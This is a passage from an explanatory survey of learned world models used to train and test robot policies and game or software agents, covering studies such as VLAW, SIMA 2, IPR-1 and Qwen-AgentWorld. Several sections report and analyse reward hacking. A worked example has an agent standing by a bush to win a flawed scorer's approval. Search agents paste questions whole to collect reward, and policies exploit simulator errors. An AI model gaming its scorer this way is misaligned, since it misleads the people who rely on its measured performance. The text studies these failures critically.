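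### Seven learned worlds and a true simulator

Dreamer 4 and Kieto each tested one design. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena 2.0*, compared seven world models as places to train the same robot policy, π0.5. They used two tasks from a simulator of two-armed robots, which were to press a bell and to adjust a bottle:

1. They collected 3,000 recordings in the simulator, made by two policies of different skill and by the simulator's own planner, and used them to adapt the world models.
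2. They trained π0.5 to imitate 1,000 expert recordings.
3. The policy practised in each world model. It made four attempts at a time, a reward model scored them, and an algorithm made the actions in the better attempts more likely.
4. They tested the result in the simulator, where a program checks whether the robot has succeeded.

Success in step 4 therefore does not depend on the learned world or the learned reward. The table shows the results with a reward model trained on the same 3,000 recordings.

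| Where the policy practised | Press the bell | Adjust the bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| iVideoGPT | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| IRASim | 53.1% | 61.3% |
| OpenSora | 56.3% | 60.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 67.4% | 63.5% |
| RoboScape | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| WoVR | 75.0% | 67.2% |
| The true simulator | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Practice helped in every learned world. In the best one for each task, the policy improved about two thirds to three quarters as much as it did in the true simulator. Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other rewards, one from a general vision-language model and one that measured how closely the picture resembled the goal. All 42 combinations of model, reward and task beat imitation alone, and WoVR and Ctrl-World still did best. The choice of reward still affected the results, and on the bell task the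 seven world models averaged 63% with the trained reward model and 58% with the vision-language model.

Ctrl-World beat Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on both tasks with all three rewards. In the original WorldArena tests, Cosmos-Predict 2.5 had clearer frames, but Ctrl-World followed the robot's movements more accurately. This fits the view that how accurately a model responds to actions matters more than how clear its frames are, although the two models can differ in many other ways.

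The smaller gains in the table are doubtful. Jin and colleagues trained each policy once, tested it several times during training and reported its best score. Picking the best of several scores favours lucky ones, so an improvement of one or two points, such as iVideoGPT's on the bottle, may not be real. Gains of 15 to 30 points are too large to explain that way. But reporting the best score would also hide a collapse like the one Kieto saw, since the reported score would be the same even if the policy later got much worse. The researchers used no KL penalty to prevent a collapse, though they report steady progress on the bell.

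The tasks already had a simulator, which supplied all the recordings, so the experiment does not show that learned worlds save effort. For a task without a simulator, the 3,000 recordings would have to come from real robots. A round of practice took 8 to 29 minutes on two graphics chips, depending on the world model. In a pilot on a real robot, each policy made ten attempts to lift a bottle. The policies trained in WoVR and Ctrl-World got 25% and 30% of the way through the task on average, compared with 10% for imitation alone.

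## Whether the gains carry over to physical robots

In the pilot by Jin and colleagues, each policy made only ten attempts at one task on a real arm. Other groups have run larger tests on hardware, some using a learned world to produce training data and others using it to test finished policies. Training requires the learned world to show attempts that would have worked on the robot, while testing also requires policies to fail in that world where they would fail on the robot.

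### Demonstrations recorded inside a model

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes small world models built for a two-armed robot. The six real tasks were grasping a mug, routing a rope through clips, collecting a rope, pushing a T-shaped block, packing a box and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each task, one person operated the robot for about six hours and recorded about 600 episodes of play, handling the objects without trying to give a polished demonstration.

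The model compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers and predicts the next grid from the recent ones and the robot's commands. It needs very few cleaning steps, and the researchers added a little noise to past frames during training to limit drift. It runs at 15 frames a second on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and stayed stable for more than ten minutes, compared with the minute or so that Genie 4 allows. But it has much less to keep track of, because its pictures are 128 pixels square and the researchers restricted some movements. In the block-pushing task, for instance, the grippers only slide across the table.

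To record a demonstration, a person moves a control device or presses keys and watches the generated robot respond. The objects it handles, such as a mug, are also generated. Wang and colleagues collected 100 demonstrations of each task this way and 100 on the real robot, from the same starting positions. They then trained imitation policies on mixtures of the two, from all generated to all real, and ran each policy ten times per task on the real robot. The table shows the average scores for three of the policies when trained on only generated or only real demonstrations. The scores include partial credit, such as one point for grasping the mug and another for placing it on the plate.

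| Policy | 100 generated demonstrations | 100 real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

With so few trials, the differences for Diffusion Policy and ACT mean little. Wang and colleagues call the results comparable overall, but π0.5 generally improved as the share of real data rose, and a gap of nearly 16 points is probably not due to chance alone.

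These policies learned by copying people who had operated the robot in the model, not through their own trial and error there. Still, a demonstration is useful only if the same movements work on a real table, so the model's responses must have been roughly right for these tasks.

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (2026) introduced a system called 3D World Simulator, which predicts the scene in three dimensions instead of predicting pictures:

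1. Depth cameras turn the table, the objects and the arms into a cloud of coloured points. Sensors on the fingertips add points that record touch.
2. An encoder compresses the cloud into a coarse three-dimensional grid.
3. A second network predicts the next grid from the last five and the robot's movement.
4. A decoder turns the predicted grid back into points, which a program can draw from any camera position.

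The system runs at 50 steps a second and learned each task from about 200 real episodes, or two hours of recordings. Its developers compared 100 generated demonstrations with 100 real ones on three tasks, averaging the results over four kinds of policy. In one task, the robot has to push a plug into a socket that its other hand mostly hides from the camera. Policies trained on generated pictures and generated touch did about as well as those trained on real pictures and real touch, and much better than those trained on real pictures without touch. Generated touch would not help if the model got the moment or place of contact badly wrong.

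The same paper shows why developers' comparisons with rival systems need caution. Interactive World Simulator scored a PSNR of 12.6 in the paper's test, the worst of the video models, though its own developers had measured 25.8. That test required several camera views and depth, which the system does not normally produce.

### A policy and a world model that correct each other

Interactive World Simulator needs a person to show the robot what to do. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, let the policy make its own attempts. They started with π0.5 and with *Ctrl-World*, a video model that accepts a robot's movements and had learned from a large collection of recordings of the same kind of arm. The five tasks were stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping marks off a whiteboard, scooping snacks into a bowl and drawing a circle. After 25 expert demonstrations of each, training went in rounds:

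1. The real robot attempts each task 50 times, and a person notes whether it succeeded.
2. The researchers train the world model further on these attempts, mixed with its original recordings so that it does not lose what it knew.
3. The policy makes 500 attempts at each task inside the world model.
4. A vision-language model watches the generated attempts and keeps those that it rates more than 80% likely to be successes.
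5. The policy learns to imitate the successful attempts, both real and generated.

The third step helps because the policy acts a little differently each time. After the robot failed to pick up the scoop in one real attempt, the researchers could restart in the model from the first picture from that attempt, let the policy try many times and train on the attempts that worked.

Step 2 matters because expert recordings contain few failures. Guo and colleagues took 50 recorded clips of the robot touching an object, replayed the movements in two versions of the model, and checked whether the generated outcome matched the real one.

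| World model's extra training data | Real successes shown correctly | Real failures shown correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 9 of 20 |
| Expert demonstrations and the robot's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 19 of 20 |

The first version of the model showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. A policy that practised in it would have learned to repeat grasps that miss, a problem called model exploitation. Training the model on the robot's own failures almost eliminated this error, but the model then showed two more successes as failures.

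To find out what the generated attempts contributed, the researchers trained a second policy with the same number of real attempts per round but no world model. This policy learned only by imitating its own successful real attempts. They tested each policy 50 times per task on the real robot.

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
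| Real and generated successes | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The world model raised the success rate by 11.6 points after two rounds, a difference too large to put down to chance in 250 attempts. It helped most on drawing (78% against 56%) and scooping (92% against 74%), and least on stacking and opening a book, where both policies already succeeded more than 80% of the time. Another method, DSRL, leaves the policy's network unchanged and searches for better random inputs to it. Its success rate was only 50.0%, though the researchers tested it just ten times per task.

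Most of the improvement came from real practice. Imitating real successes alone raised the average by 29 points, and adding the generated attempts raised it by another 12. On the drawing task, results got worse when the researchers halved the number of generated attempts or left the real successes out of the policy's training.

### Testing policies without the robot

A developer can test a learned world by comparing a policy's success there with its success on hardware. Wang and colleagues did this for four tasks, with 20 starting positions each, using policies from several stages of training. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across tasks. In three of the tasks, policies scored slightly higher in the simulator than on hardware. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* also reports a strong correlation on its three tasks.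 So does Yang, in *WorldGym*, for policies that started from a real robot's first camera image and then acted entirely in generated video.

Including half-trained policies makes a high correlation easier to get, because even a less accurate simulator can separate a policy that has barely learned the task from one that has mastered it. Developers more often have to choose between two good policies, which requires a more accurate simulator.

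The most thorough test is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025). The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on a large collection of robot recordings to generate the views from a robot's four cameras, given its planned positions. They ran eight versions of a policy in this simulator on five tabletop tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including some instructions that were misspelled or in Spanish. People watched each eight-second video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The team also ran the policies on a real two-armed robot, making more than 1,600 attempts over the whole study. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real robot achieved.

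The team then changed the scenes. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, and the team built the same scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the unfamiliar object most. Tests on the real robot confirmed this ranking, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success. The videos also showed why policies failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a more familiar banana.

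The team also used the simulator to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The team recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same. The simulator can be useful for this even if its success rates are inaccurate, because developers can check each danger it shows on hardware, though this won't reveal dangers the simulator misses.

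Waymo (2026) is trying something similar with cars. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3 and generates both camera images and lidar, which are laser measurements of how far away things are. Engineers can change the weather, move other vehicles, or test whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded. They can also generate events the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo argues that this is possible because Genie 3 learned from a huge variety of video, and that simulators trained only on a company's own driving can't do it.

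Waymo's announcement includes no figures on how closely the car's behaviour in generated traffic matches its behaviour on the road. The company could measure that for ordinary driving, since its cars have covered nearly 200 million miles without a driver. But it has almost no road data on meeting an elephant, and it can't stage a tornado. A learned simulator is most useful for rare scenes like these, which are often the hardest for its developers to check.

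### Right order, wrong numbers

A simulator can make two kinds of mistake about an attempt. It can turn a real success into a failure, or a real failure into a success. Call the rates of these mistakes m and f. If a policy really succeeds with probability s, its success rate in the simulator is:

s × (1 − m) + (1 − s) × f

Guo and colleagues' 50 clips give realistic values. The model that had seen only experts turned 2 of 30 successes into failures (m = 7%) and 11 of 20 failures into successes (f = 55%). For the model that had also seen the robot's own attempts, m was 13% and f was 5%. Suppose these rates held for whole attempts and were the same for every policy. Three policies would then score as follows:

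| Real success | In the model that saw only experts | In the model that also saw the robot's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 38% |
| 60% | 78% | 54% |
| 80% | 86% | 70% |

Both models rank the policies correctly. The first overestimates how well they all perform, as Interactive World Simulator does slightly, and the second underestimates it, as the Veo simulator does. The Veo simulator sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere while the robot is working, which could cause an attempt to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded.

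The correlation with real success is 1 in both columns because correlation measures only whether the points lie on a straight line. A developer therefore cannot judge from a high correlation alone whether a robot that scores 86% in the simulator is ready for a customer's kitchen. The first model also narrows the gaps between scores. The gap between the two better policies shrinks from 20 points to 8, so a developer would need about five times as many attempts to detect it. That may be acceptable because simulated attempts are easy to run.

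The simulator can rank policies in the wrong order if it makes different mistakes about different policies. Suppose that on the real robot, one policy grips a cup by its side and succeeds 60% of the time, while another pinches the rim and succeeds 50% of the time. Suppose also that the simulator handles side grips well (f = 5%) but often shows a slipping rim as a secure hold (f = 55%), with m at 13% for both. In simulation, the better policy then scores 54% and the worse one 71%.

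The Gemini Robotics Team measures such reversals with mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, the team looks at the other policies ranked in the wrong order relative to it and records the largest difference in real success rate. It then averages these differences over all the policies. In the example, both policies have a difference of 10 points, so the measure is 0.10. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the team's comparison of the changed scenes scored 0.06.

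A policy trained in a simulator can learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which makes it especially likely to improve in simulation but get worse on the robot. Developers should therefore test it in a different simulated world or on the robot.

### How much real data the simulators save

Each robot simulator was trained on data from a real robot, and developers tested the smaller ones on the same tasks they had trained them on. Wang and colleagues drew the starting positions for their tests from the same range as the simulator's training data. Guo and colleagues say their model is accurate on the tasks for which they had collected attempts. So a developer needs the robot, the objects and several hours of recordings before the simulator can replace any work on the real robot.

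At the scale of the published experiments, Interactive World Simulator used more real data than it replaced. Its 600 episodes of play contain about 200 minutes of movement. An average demonstration lasted roughly 10 seconds in most tasks and 50 seconds in block pushing, so 100 real demonstrations would have contained about 17 minutes of movement, or 83 for block pushing. 3D World Simulator likewise learned from 200 real episodes per task to replace 100.

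Recording 600 episodes in six hours works out at 36 seconds each, including the time between episodes. If a real demonstration takes about as long, the simulator begins to save robot time once people have recorded more than 600 demonstrations in it. Wang and colleagues compared it with a coded simulator of block pushing and found that policies improved about equally fast with demonstrations from either source as the number grew from 5 to 100. They did not go beyond 100, so nobody knows whether a policy would keep improving with thousands of demonstrations from a simulator trained on the same six hours of play, or whether the model's errors would limit it.

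Testing policies in the simulator can make up sooner for the robot time spent collecting play data. Suppose a laboratory wants to compare four policies at five stages of training, each from 20 starting positions. On the robot, those 400 attempts would take nearly seven hours at a minute each, including the time to put the objects back. Running the comparison in the simulator would save as much robot time as the play data took to collect.

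VLAW gives the clearest measure of how much real practice a world model can replace, because it compares two policies that had the same real practice. With the world model, the policy reached 74.4% after one round of real attempts, while without it the policy needed two rounds to reach 75.2%. The generated attempts therefore replaced about 50 real attempts per task, half of the total. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the 500 generated attempts per task used in each round. It also doesn't account for the recordings Ctrl-World first learned from, which other projects can reuse.

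Wang and colleagues answer that most laboratories can manage six hours of recording, and that anyone can then collect demonstrations without a robot. Guo and colleagues expect better video models and more robot recordings to make training in world models a powerful way to develop general robot policies.

### New objects, rooms and robots

A simulator would avoid this circularity if it could learn from some objects, places and robots and then make correct predictions about others. The evidence is strongest for objects. When the Gemini Robotics Team ran tests with objects new to the policies, the simulator correctly predicted how badly the policies would do. It was less useful for choosing between policies, because they all did so poorly that they differed little. The demonstrations that Gu and colleagues generated with GeniWorld also helped a real robot most when the objects were unfamiliar.

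Another version of 3D World Simulator was trained on recordings of 198 everyday objects, many of them soft. It was then used to plan a robot arm's movements for handling a cloth, a rope, a piece of foam and a toy sloth. The model had not seen these objects or the arm before, but the paper reports that planning worked on the real arm without further training. In separate tests on recordings, the model's predicted shapes were off by 12.1 millimetres for unfamiliar objects and 9.6 for familiar ones.

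*PointWorld* goes further with another model that predicts points in space. Using this single pretrained model, a real arm pushed objects, handled soft and hinged ones, and used tools, starting from a single picture taken outside the laboratory and without demonstrations or further training. Like V-JEPA 2, both systems replan as they go and can correct for a wrong prediction, whereas a policy trained on long generated attempts would have learned the mistake.

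*SyncWorld* gives its model a short clip of the robot arm moving each joint in turn, and the model infers from the clip how commands correspond to movements in the picture. The model therefore does not need retraining for each new robot or camera, but it does not learn from the clip how heavy the objects are.

The evidence for transfer is weakest for new rooms. Putting a coloured cloth on a table is a much smaller change than moving to a different kitchen, and neither VLAW nor either of the two simulators that produced demonstrations yielded a policy that worked in a room missing from the recordings. 3D World Simulator covers an area of only 52 by 32 centimetres. Its developers can place a realistic background around that area, but the background doesn't respond to the robot's actions. Their next goal is to simulate scenes with several rooms and robots that move between them.

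## Whether many simulated worlds produce a general agent

The robots in these experiments practised a few tasks in models of their own workbenches. A general agent would have to cope with places that nobody had prepared it for, and the Genie teams expect agents to learn to do this by practising in many varied worlds. The most direct test so far is SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for video games. It practised briefly in Genie 3 worlds but learned most of its skills in ten worlds that programmers had written.

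### Ten coded worlds

The first SIMA followed short instructions such as "Go to the campfire" and understood only the words in its training recordings. For SIMA 2, Google DeepMind started from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model that already handled text, images and video. The agent sees the game screen and reads an instruction. It answers in text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements, and it can also write down its reasoning or reply to the user. Training had two stages:

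1. **Imitation.** The model learned from recordings of people playing, with an instruction attached to each stretch of play. In some sessions, one person gave live orders and another carried them out, so the instruction really did come before the action. The larger Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings. The researchers mixed in ordinary Gemini training data so that the model would not forget what it knew.
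2. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent attempted tasks that each consisted of a saved moment in a game, an instruction and a program to check the result.

Three of the ten environments were research simulators, and the other seven were commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Neither stage used generated worlds.

On tasks in these ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and nearly as often as experienced human players with the same time limits. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, which was hard for people. SIMA 2 was weakest at fighting and gathering resources.

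The researchers gave SIMA 2 a harder test in two games it had never played. In Minecraft, they used 50 types of task, each with 15 random starting points. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 types, while the first SIMA managed two, digging up dirt and fighting a spider. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 also beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points. People who knew video games but not these two succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at a selection of the Minecraft tasks and 32% at a selection from ASKA. Google DeepMind warns against comparing these results closely with the agent's, because people failed mostly by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by exploring badly.

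The figure of 26 measures breadth more than reliability, since a type presumably counts even if the agent succeeded from only one of its 15 starting points. Gemini's original training had also included text and pictures about Minecraft. ASKA is a better test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game because players first got access to it in June 2024, though it requires much the same gathering, building and fighting as the training games.

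SIMA 2 gives good evidence that skills from a few coded worlds carry over to new worlds of a similar kind. The researchers did not vary the number of training worlds, so the experiment can't show whether a hundred would have been better than ten. It also can't separate what the agent learned in the games from what it got from Gemini.

### Where tasks and rewards come from

In a research simulator, a program can look up whether the agent has picked up a piece of wood. Commercial games usually don't make that information available, so Google DeepMind wrote programs that search the screen for text, such as a message announcing a new item. These programs count a success only if the text stays on the screen for several seconds. Neither check works in a Genie 3 world, so something else has to score the attempts as well as set the tasks.

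Google DeepMind used Gemini models both to set tasks for SIMA 2 and to mark its attempts. One model looks at the agent's surroundings and proposes a task that the agent can probably do from there. It can also use the agent's past scores to set more of the tasks the agent does badly. A second model watches a video of each attempt and marks it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly. The researchers used a small set of recordings to adjust the marking instructions until the marks agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts. SIMA 2 then trains on its own marked attempts, and the cycle repeats without human players.

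A flawed scorer can badly mislead this training. Suppose an agent learns to gather berries by imitating whichever of its own attempts the scorer accepts. Honest attempts yield berries 40% of the time. The scorer accepts every success and, by mistake, a tenth of the failures, so it accepts 46% of honest attempts. At first, in 1% of attempts, the agent instead walks up to the bush and stands there. This never yields berries, but it looks like gathering from behind, so the scorer accepts it 60% of the time. In each round of training, the ratio of standing to honest attempts grows by a factor of 0.60/0.46, or about 1.3. After 18 rounds, the agent stands by the bush in more than half of its attempts. Its average score has risen from 46% to 54%, while its real success rate has fallen from 40% to 18%.

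In a coded game, a developer can catch this by counting berries. In a generated world, somebody has to watch the videos.

Badly chosen tasks can do harm even when the scoring is perfect. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) trained language models to search an encyclopedia of invented people and answer questions about them. A program generated both the questions and the correct answers. Most questions made the agent follow a chain of relationships, such as the sister of the friend of somebody's parent. When the researchers added questions that singled out a person by a rare attribute, the agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box, which found the right article at once. This earned them rewards, but they stopped breaking questions into steps and then did worse at real searches.

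### Practice in ASKA and Genie 3

Google DeepMind first tried the training cycle in ASKA on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. But the scores came from the same Gemini scorer used to train the agent, so an agent that had only learned to get higher scores from it, without getting better at the tasks, would have shown the same improvement.

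In the next experiment, the researchers let the task setter choose what the agent practised, then typed instructions to guide it through the opening of ASKA. It got much further than SIMA 2 had before the extra practice, and built a shelter within an hour. The game's own program determines whether a shelter exists, so a lenient scorer can't explain that result.

The researchers first showed examples of SIMA 2 walking to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 streets and landscapes, where it had not practised, but gave no success rate. They then ran the training cycle in a set of city worlds, with tasks like finding a lollipop in a candy store, and kept a set of natural landscapes only for testing. The marks Gemini gave the agent rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the landscape tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom.

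This is the only experiment covered here in which an agent improved by its own practice in worlds made by a general generator. All the measured gains are in marks given by the Gemini scorer. Testing in new landscapes shows that the agent had not just memorised the streets, but it may still have learned how to get high marks from the scorer, because the same scorer marked both the practice and the new landscapes. The tasks were mostly navigation, which requires the scenery to stay in place but hardly tests whether objects respond correctly. The researchers did not test whether practice in Genie 3 made the agent better at ASKA or Minecraft, or whether the same amount of extra practice in coded games would have helped as much.

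### A thousand games

A better test of variety is to train the same agent on more and more worlds and measure its performance in others. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues did this in *IPR-1* with 863 old console games, 134 simple browser games and 3 commercial ones. People played each game for four minutes, producing about 67 hours of recordings.

A practical difficulty with so many games is that the same key does different things. The up key may make a character jump in one game and tilt the camera in another. Zhang and colleagues therefore built the agent in three steps:

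1. A network learns a shared set of action codes from the recordings. It looks at how the picture moves after each action, so that similar movements tend to get the same code in different games.
2. A world model learns to predict what follows each code. It predicts an abstract description of the next frame, as LeCun recommends, along with the reward to expect.
3. A vision-language model with 8 billion parameters proposes several sequences of codes. The world model plays each one forward a short way and scores it, and training makes the better sequences more likely. During a game, the agent carries out the best-scoring one.

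The researchers compared agents on 200 games by how long they survived, how wide a variety of scenes they reached (curiosity), and how well they did at the game's own goal (utility). In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is a person's score. The researchers prepared most rival agents in three versions, one for each measure, and the table shows the best score from any version.

| | Survival | Curiosity | Utility |
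|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Reinforcement learning without a world model (PPO) | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.19 |
| The 8-billion-parameter model before training | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| IPR-1 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.49 |

IPR-1 had the best average rank of any AI system and was the only one to do fairly well on all three. Its lead over GPT-5 is weak evidence of general ability, because the 200 games resemble the collection IPR-1 trained on and GPT-5 got no practice. Plain reinforcement learning did better than IPR-1 at the games' own goals, and every system died far sooner than a person did.

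To test the effect of variety, Zhang and colleagues set aside 50 games, trained the agent on increasing numbers of the others, and ran it on the 50 without further practice. All three scores rose steadily with the number of training games. This supports the idea that variety produces more general agents, at least within the range that a thousand small games cover. The researchers note that their system has been tried only in games and looks only a short way ahead. Programmers wrote all the games, so the result supports variety from any source. Generated worlds would have an advantage once developers ran out of coded ones, which had not yet happened at a thousand games.

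### Worlds made of text

The agents that do long software tasks today work through text, so the worlds they train in can be text too. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to imitate seven kinds of software environment, including a command line, a search engine and an Android phone. The models read the history and the agent's latest action, then write what the environment would return. They learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments.

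To train search agents, the team had the larger model, with 397 billion parameters, simulate a search engine for about 1,000 invented worlds. One world contained a 2029 smartphone ranking with real brands and made-up models. The team told the simulator to hint at answers in its search results without giving them away, so that an agent had to open the pages. After practising there, an agent with 35 billion parameters improved its score at collecting facts from the real web from 34.0 to 50.3. The score combines how many of the agent's entries were right with how many of the required entries it found. A copy that practised with a live search engine reached 45.6.

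The difference seems to come from how hard the practice was. With the live engine, the agent found that search results often contained the answer, and the number of pages it opened per task fell from 2.5 to 1.5. In the invented worlds, the number rose to 4.0. A developer could probably get some of the same benefit by hiding parts of real search results. The comparison covers only the first 60 steps of training, so it doesn't show which agent would have done better in the end.

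Simulation helped much less without such instructions. On a benchmark of office-style jobs across 32 software applications, the agent's success rate was 32.4% before practice, 31.5% after practice in an uncontrolled simulation and 36.1% after practice in a controlled one. The controlled simulator had access to the hidden state of each environment and was set up to return errors and incomplete results. The Qwen Team found that practice helped less when the simulator started from too little detail about the environment.

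The simulator was not very accurate, either. Its imitations of a search engine scored 37.8 out of 100 when a judge compared them with real responses, though that was the best score of all the models tested. Invented worlds avoid much of this problem because there are no real facts for the simulator to get wrong, so it only has to stay consistent. Robots can't benefit in the same way, because a robot that practises pushing a cup under invented physical laws learns the wrong push for a real cup.

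Text worlds don't always need a learned model. Kabra and colleagues built theirs entirely from written rules, at almost no cost, and practice in them raised the scores of four small language models on all six tests of real searching. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on one standard test rose from 44.2 to 64.1. Practice on real Wikipedia questions worked better on tests drawn from the same edition of Wikipedia, but it gave two of the four models no advantage on newer tests.

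In its other experiment, the Qwen Team trained the 35-billion-parameter model to predict what an environment would return after an action, without any practice at acting. The team then used the model as an agent with no further training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software work) | 42.2 | 47.4 |
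| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital jobs) | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital jobs) | 39.8 | 49.4 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software tools) | 62.3 | 71.3 |

The prediction training did not include the last three kinds of test. The improved model often wrote down what it expected a command to do before running it. In tests on command-line jobs, these expectations were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Advocates of video generation make a similar argument about pictures, but the records here always included the actions.

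### Whether an agent needs a body

Silver and Sutton's case for learning from consequences also applies to agents without bodies, which can learn from a failed software test or an empty search result. The results with text worlds support this kind of practice, and learning to predict from records of it, but they are not evidence that a general agent has to move around in a space.

The best evidence for embodied training is that Gemini models did badly without it. Google DeepMind tested ordinary Gemini models on the tasks in its ten training environments. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even after the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. They concluded that training on text and images does not teach models to act in such worlds, and that developers have to train this skill explicitly.

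That was true of the Gemini models of 2025 but may change as models improve. GPT-6 Astra learned to play hide-and-seek without any embodied training, though it acted by writing short programs, which is much easier for a language model than pressing the right key within three seconds. OpenAI's general-purpose models have also reportedly begun to control robots.

Embodied training may even weaken abilities the model already had. Google DeepMind gave SIMA 2 the same written tests as the Gemini model it started from. The table shows each drop in score as a share of the Gemini model's score.

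| | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model answered 60% of the science questions correctly, SIMA 2 would answer about 48%. Google DeepMind considers these losses modest, since other groups have found that training on actions alone can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation. But if embodied practice built a general understanding that helped with everything, the scores should have risen. A larger model might lose less. The researchers worked around the problem by having Gemini Pro watch the game and occasionally send instructions to SIMA 2. The two models built a campfire by following a diagram.

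An agent that has to clear a table probably needs some practice or data from a body, because text doesn't record how hard to grip a cup. The claim that embodied practice is the faster way to general ability goes much further. None of these experiments tested it fairly, which would require starting from one model, spending the same amount on training in embodied worlds and in text environments, and comparing the two results on tasks that resemble neither.

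### What a general agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which often comes up in this argument, proves that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, fixed rules and a way to get from every state to every other, and that the agent sees the whole state. The agent's goals are sequences of steps, or choices between such sequences, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

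The proof recovers a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. Suppose that a certain push knocks a cup off a table 30% of the time. We ask the agent to make that push 100 times, putting the cup back whenever it falls. Before it starts, it must choose whether to aim for at most k falls or more than k falls. As we raise k, an agent that chooses well will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches 30, which tells us that the push knocks the cup off about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of the environment.

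If P is the true probability of some outcome and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, the error is at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. With P at 0.3 and a perfect agent, the limit is 0.20 for goals of 11 steps, 0.065 for 101 steps and 0.0065 for 10,001 steps. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible one still has a limit of 0.092 at 101 steps. Rare events are an exception. If something happens once in a thousand pushes, the limit at 101 steps is more than four times its probability, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about it.

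An agent that cares only about the next moment does not need a world model. To knock the cup off right now, it needs to know which push is most likely to work, but not how likely. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

They also tested the method on an agent in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see, as long as they succeed more than half as often as the best agent. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive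 World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proved a similar result for partly hidden environments that an experimenter can reset.

Richens and colleagues take their theorem as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, since any general agent must learn one. The Qwen Team cites it in support of training agents to predict. But the theorem holds however the agent was trained. A policy trained only to imitate robot operators would also contain a world model if it became general enough, and so would one trained in coded games or on text. The theorem does not show that learning the model first is quicker, or that the agent uses the model to plan.

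The model covers the states of the agent's own environment and does not have to produce pictures. Zhu points out that a useful world model need not capture every aspect of an environment. A general software agent would have to know what commands do, but the theorem does not require it to know about objects such as cups.

The theorem does imply that becoming a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the agent's environment. Richens and colleagues add that where the environment is too complex to learn in advance, the agent has to keep learning while it works, at the speed of real interaction. Sutton distrusts synthetic data for a similar reason.

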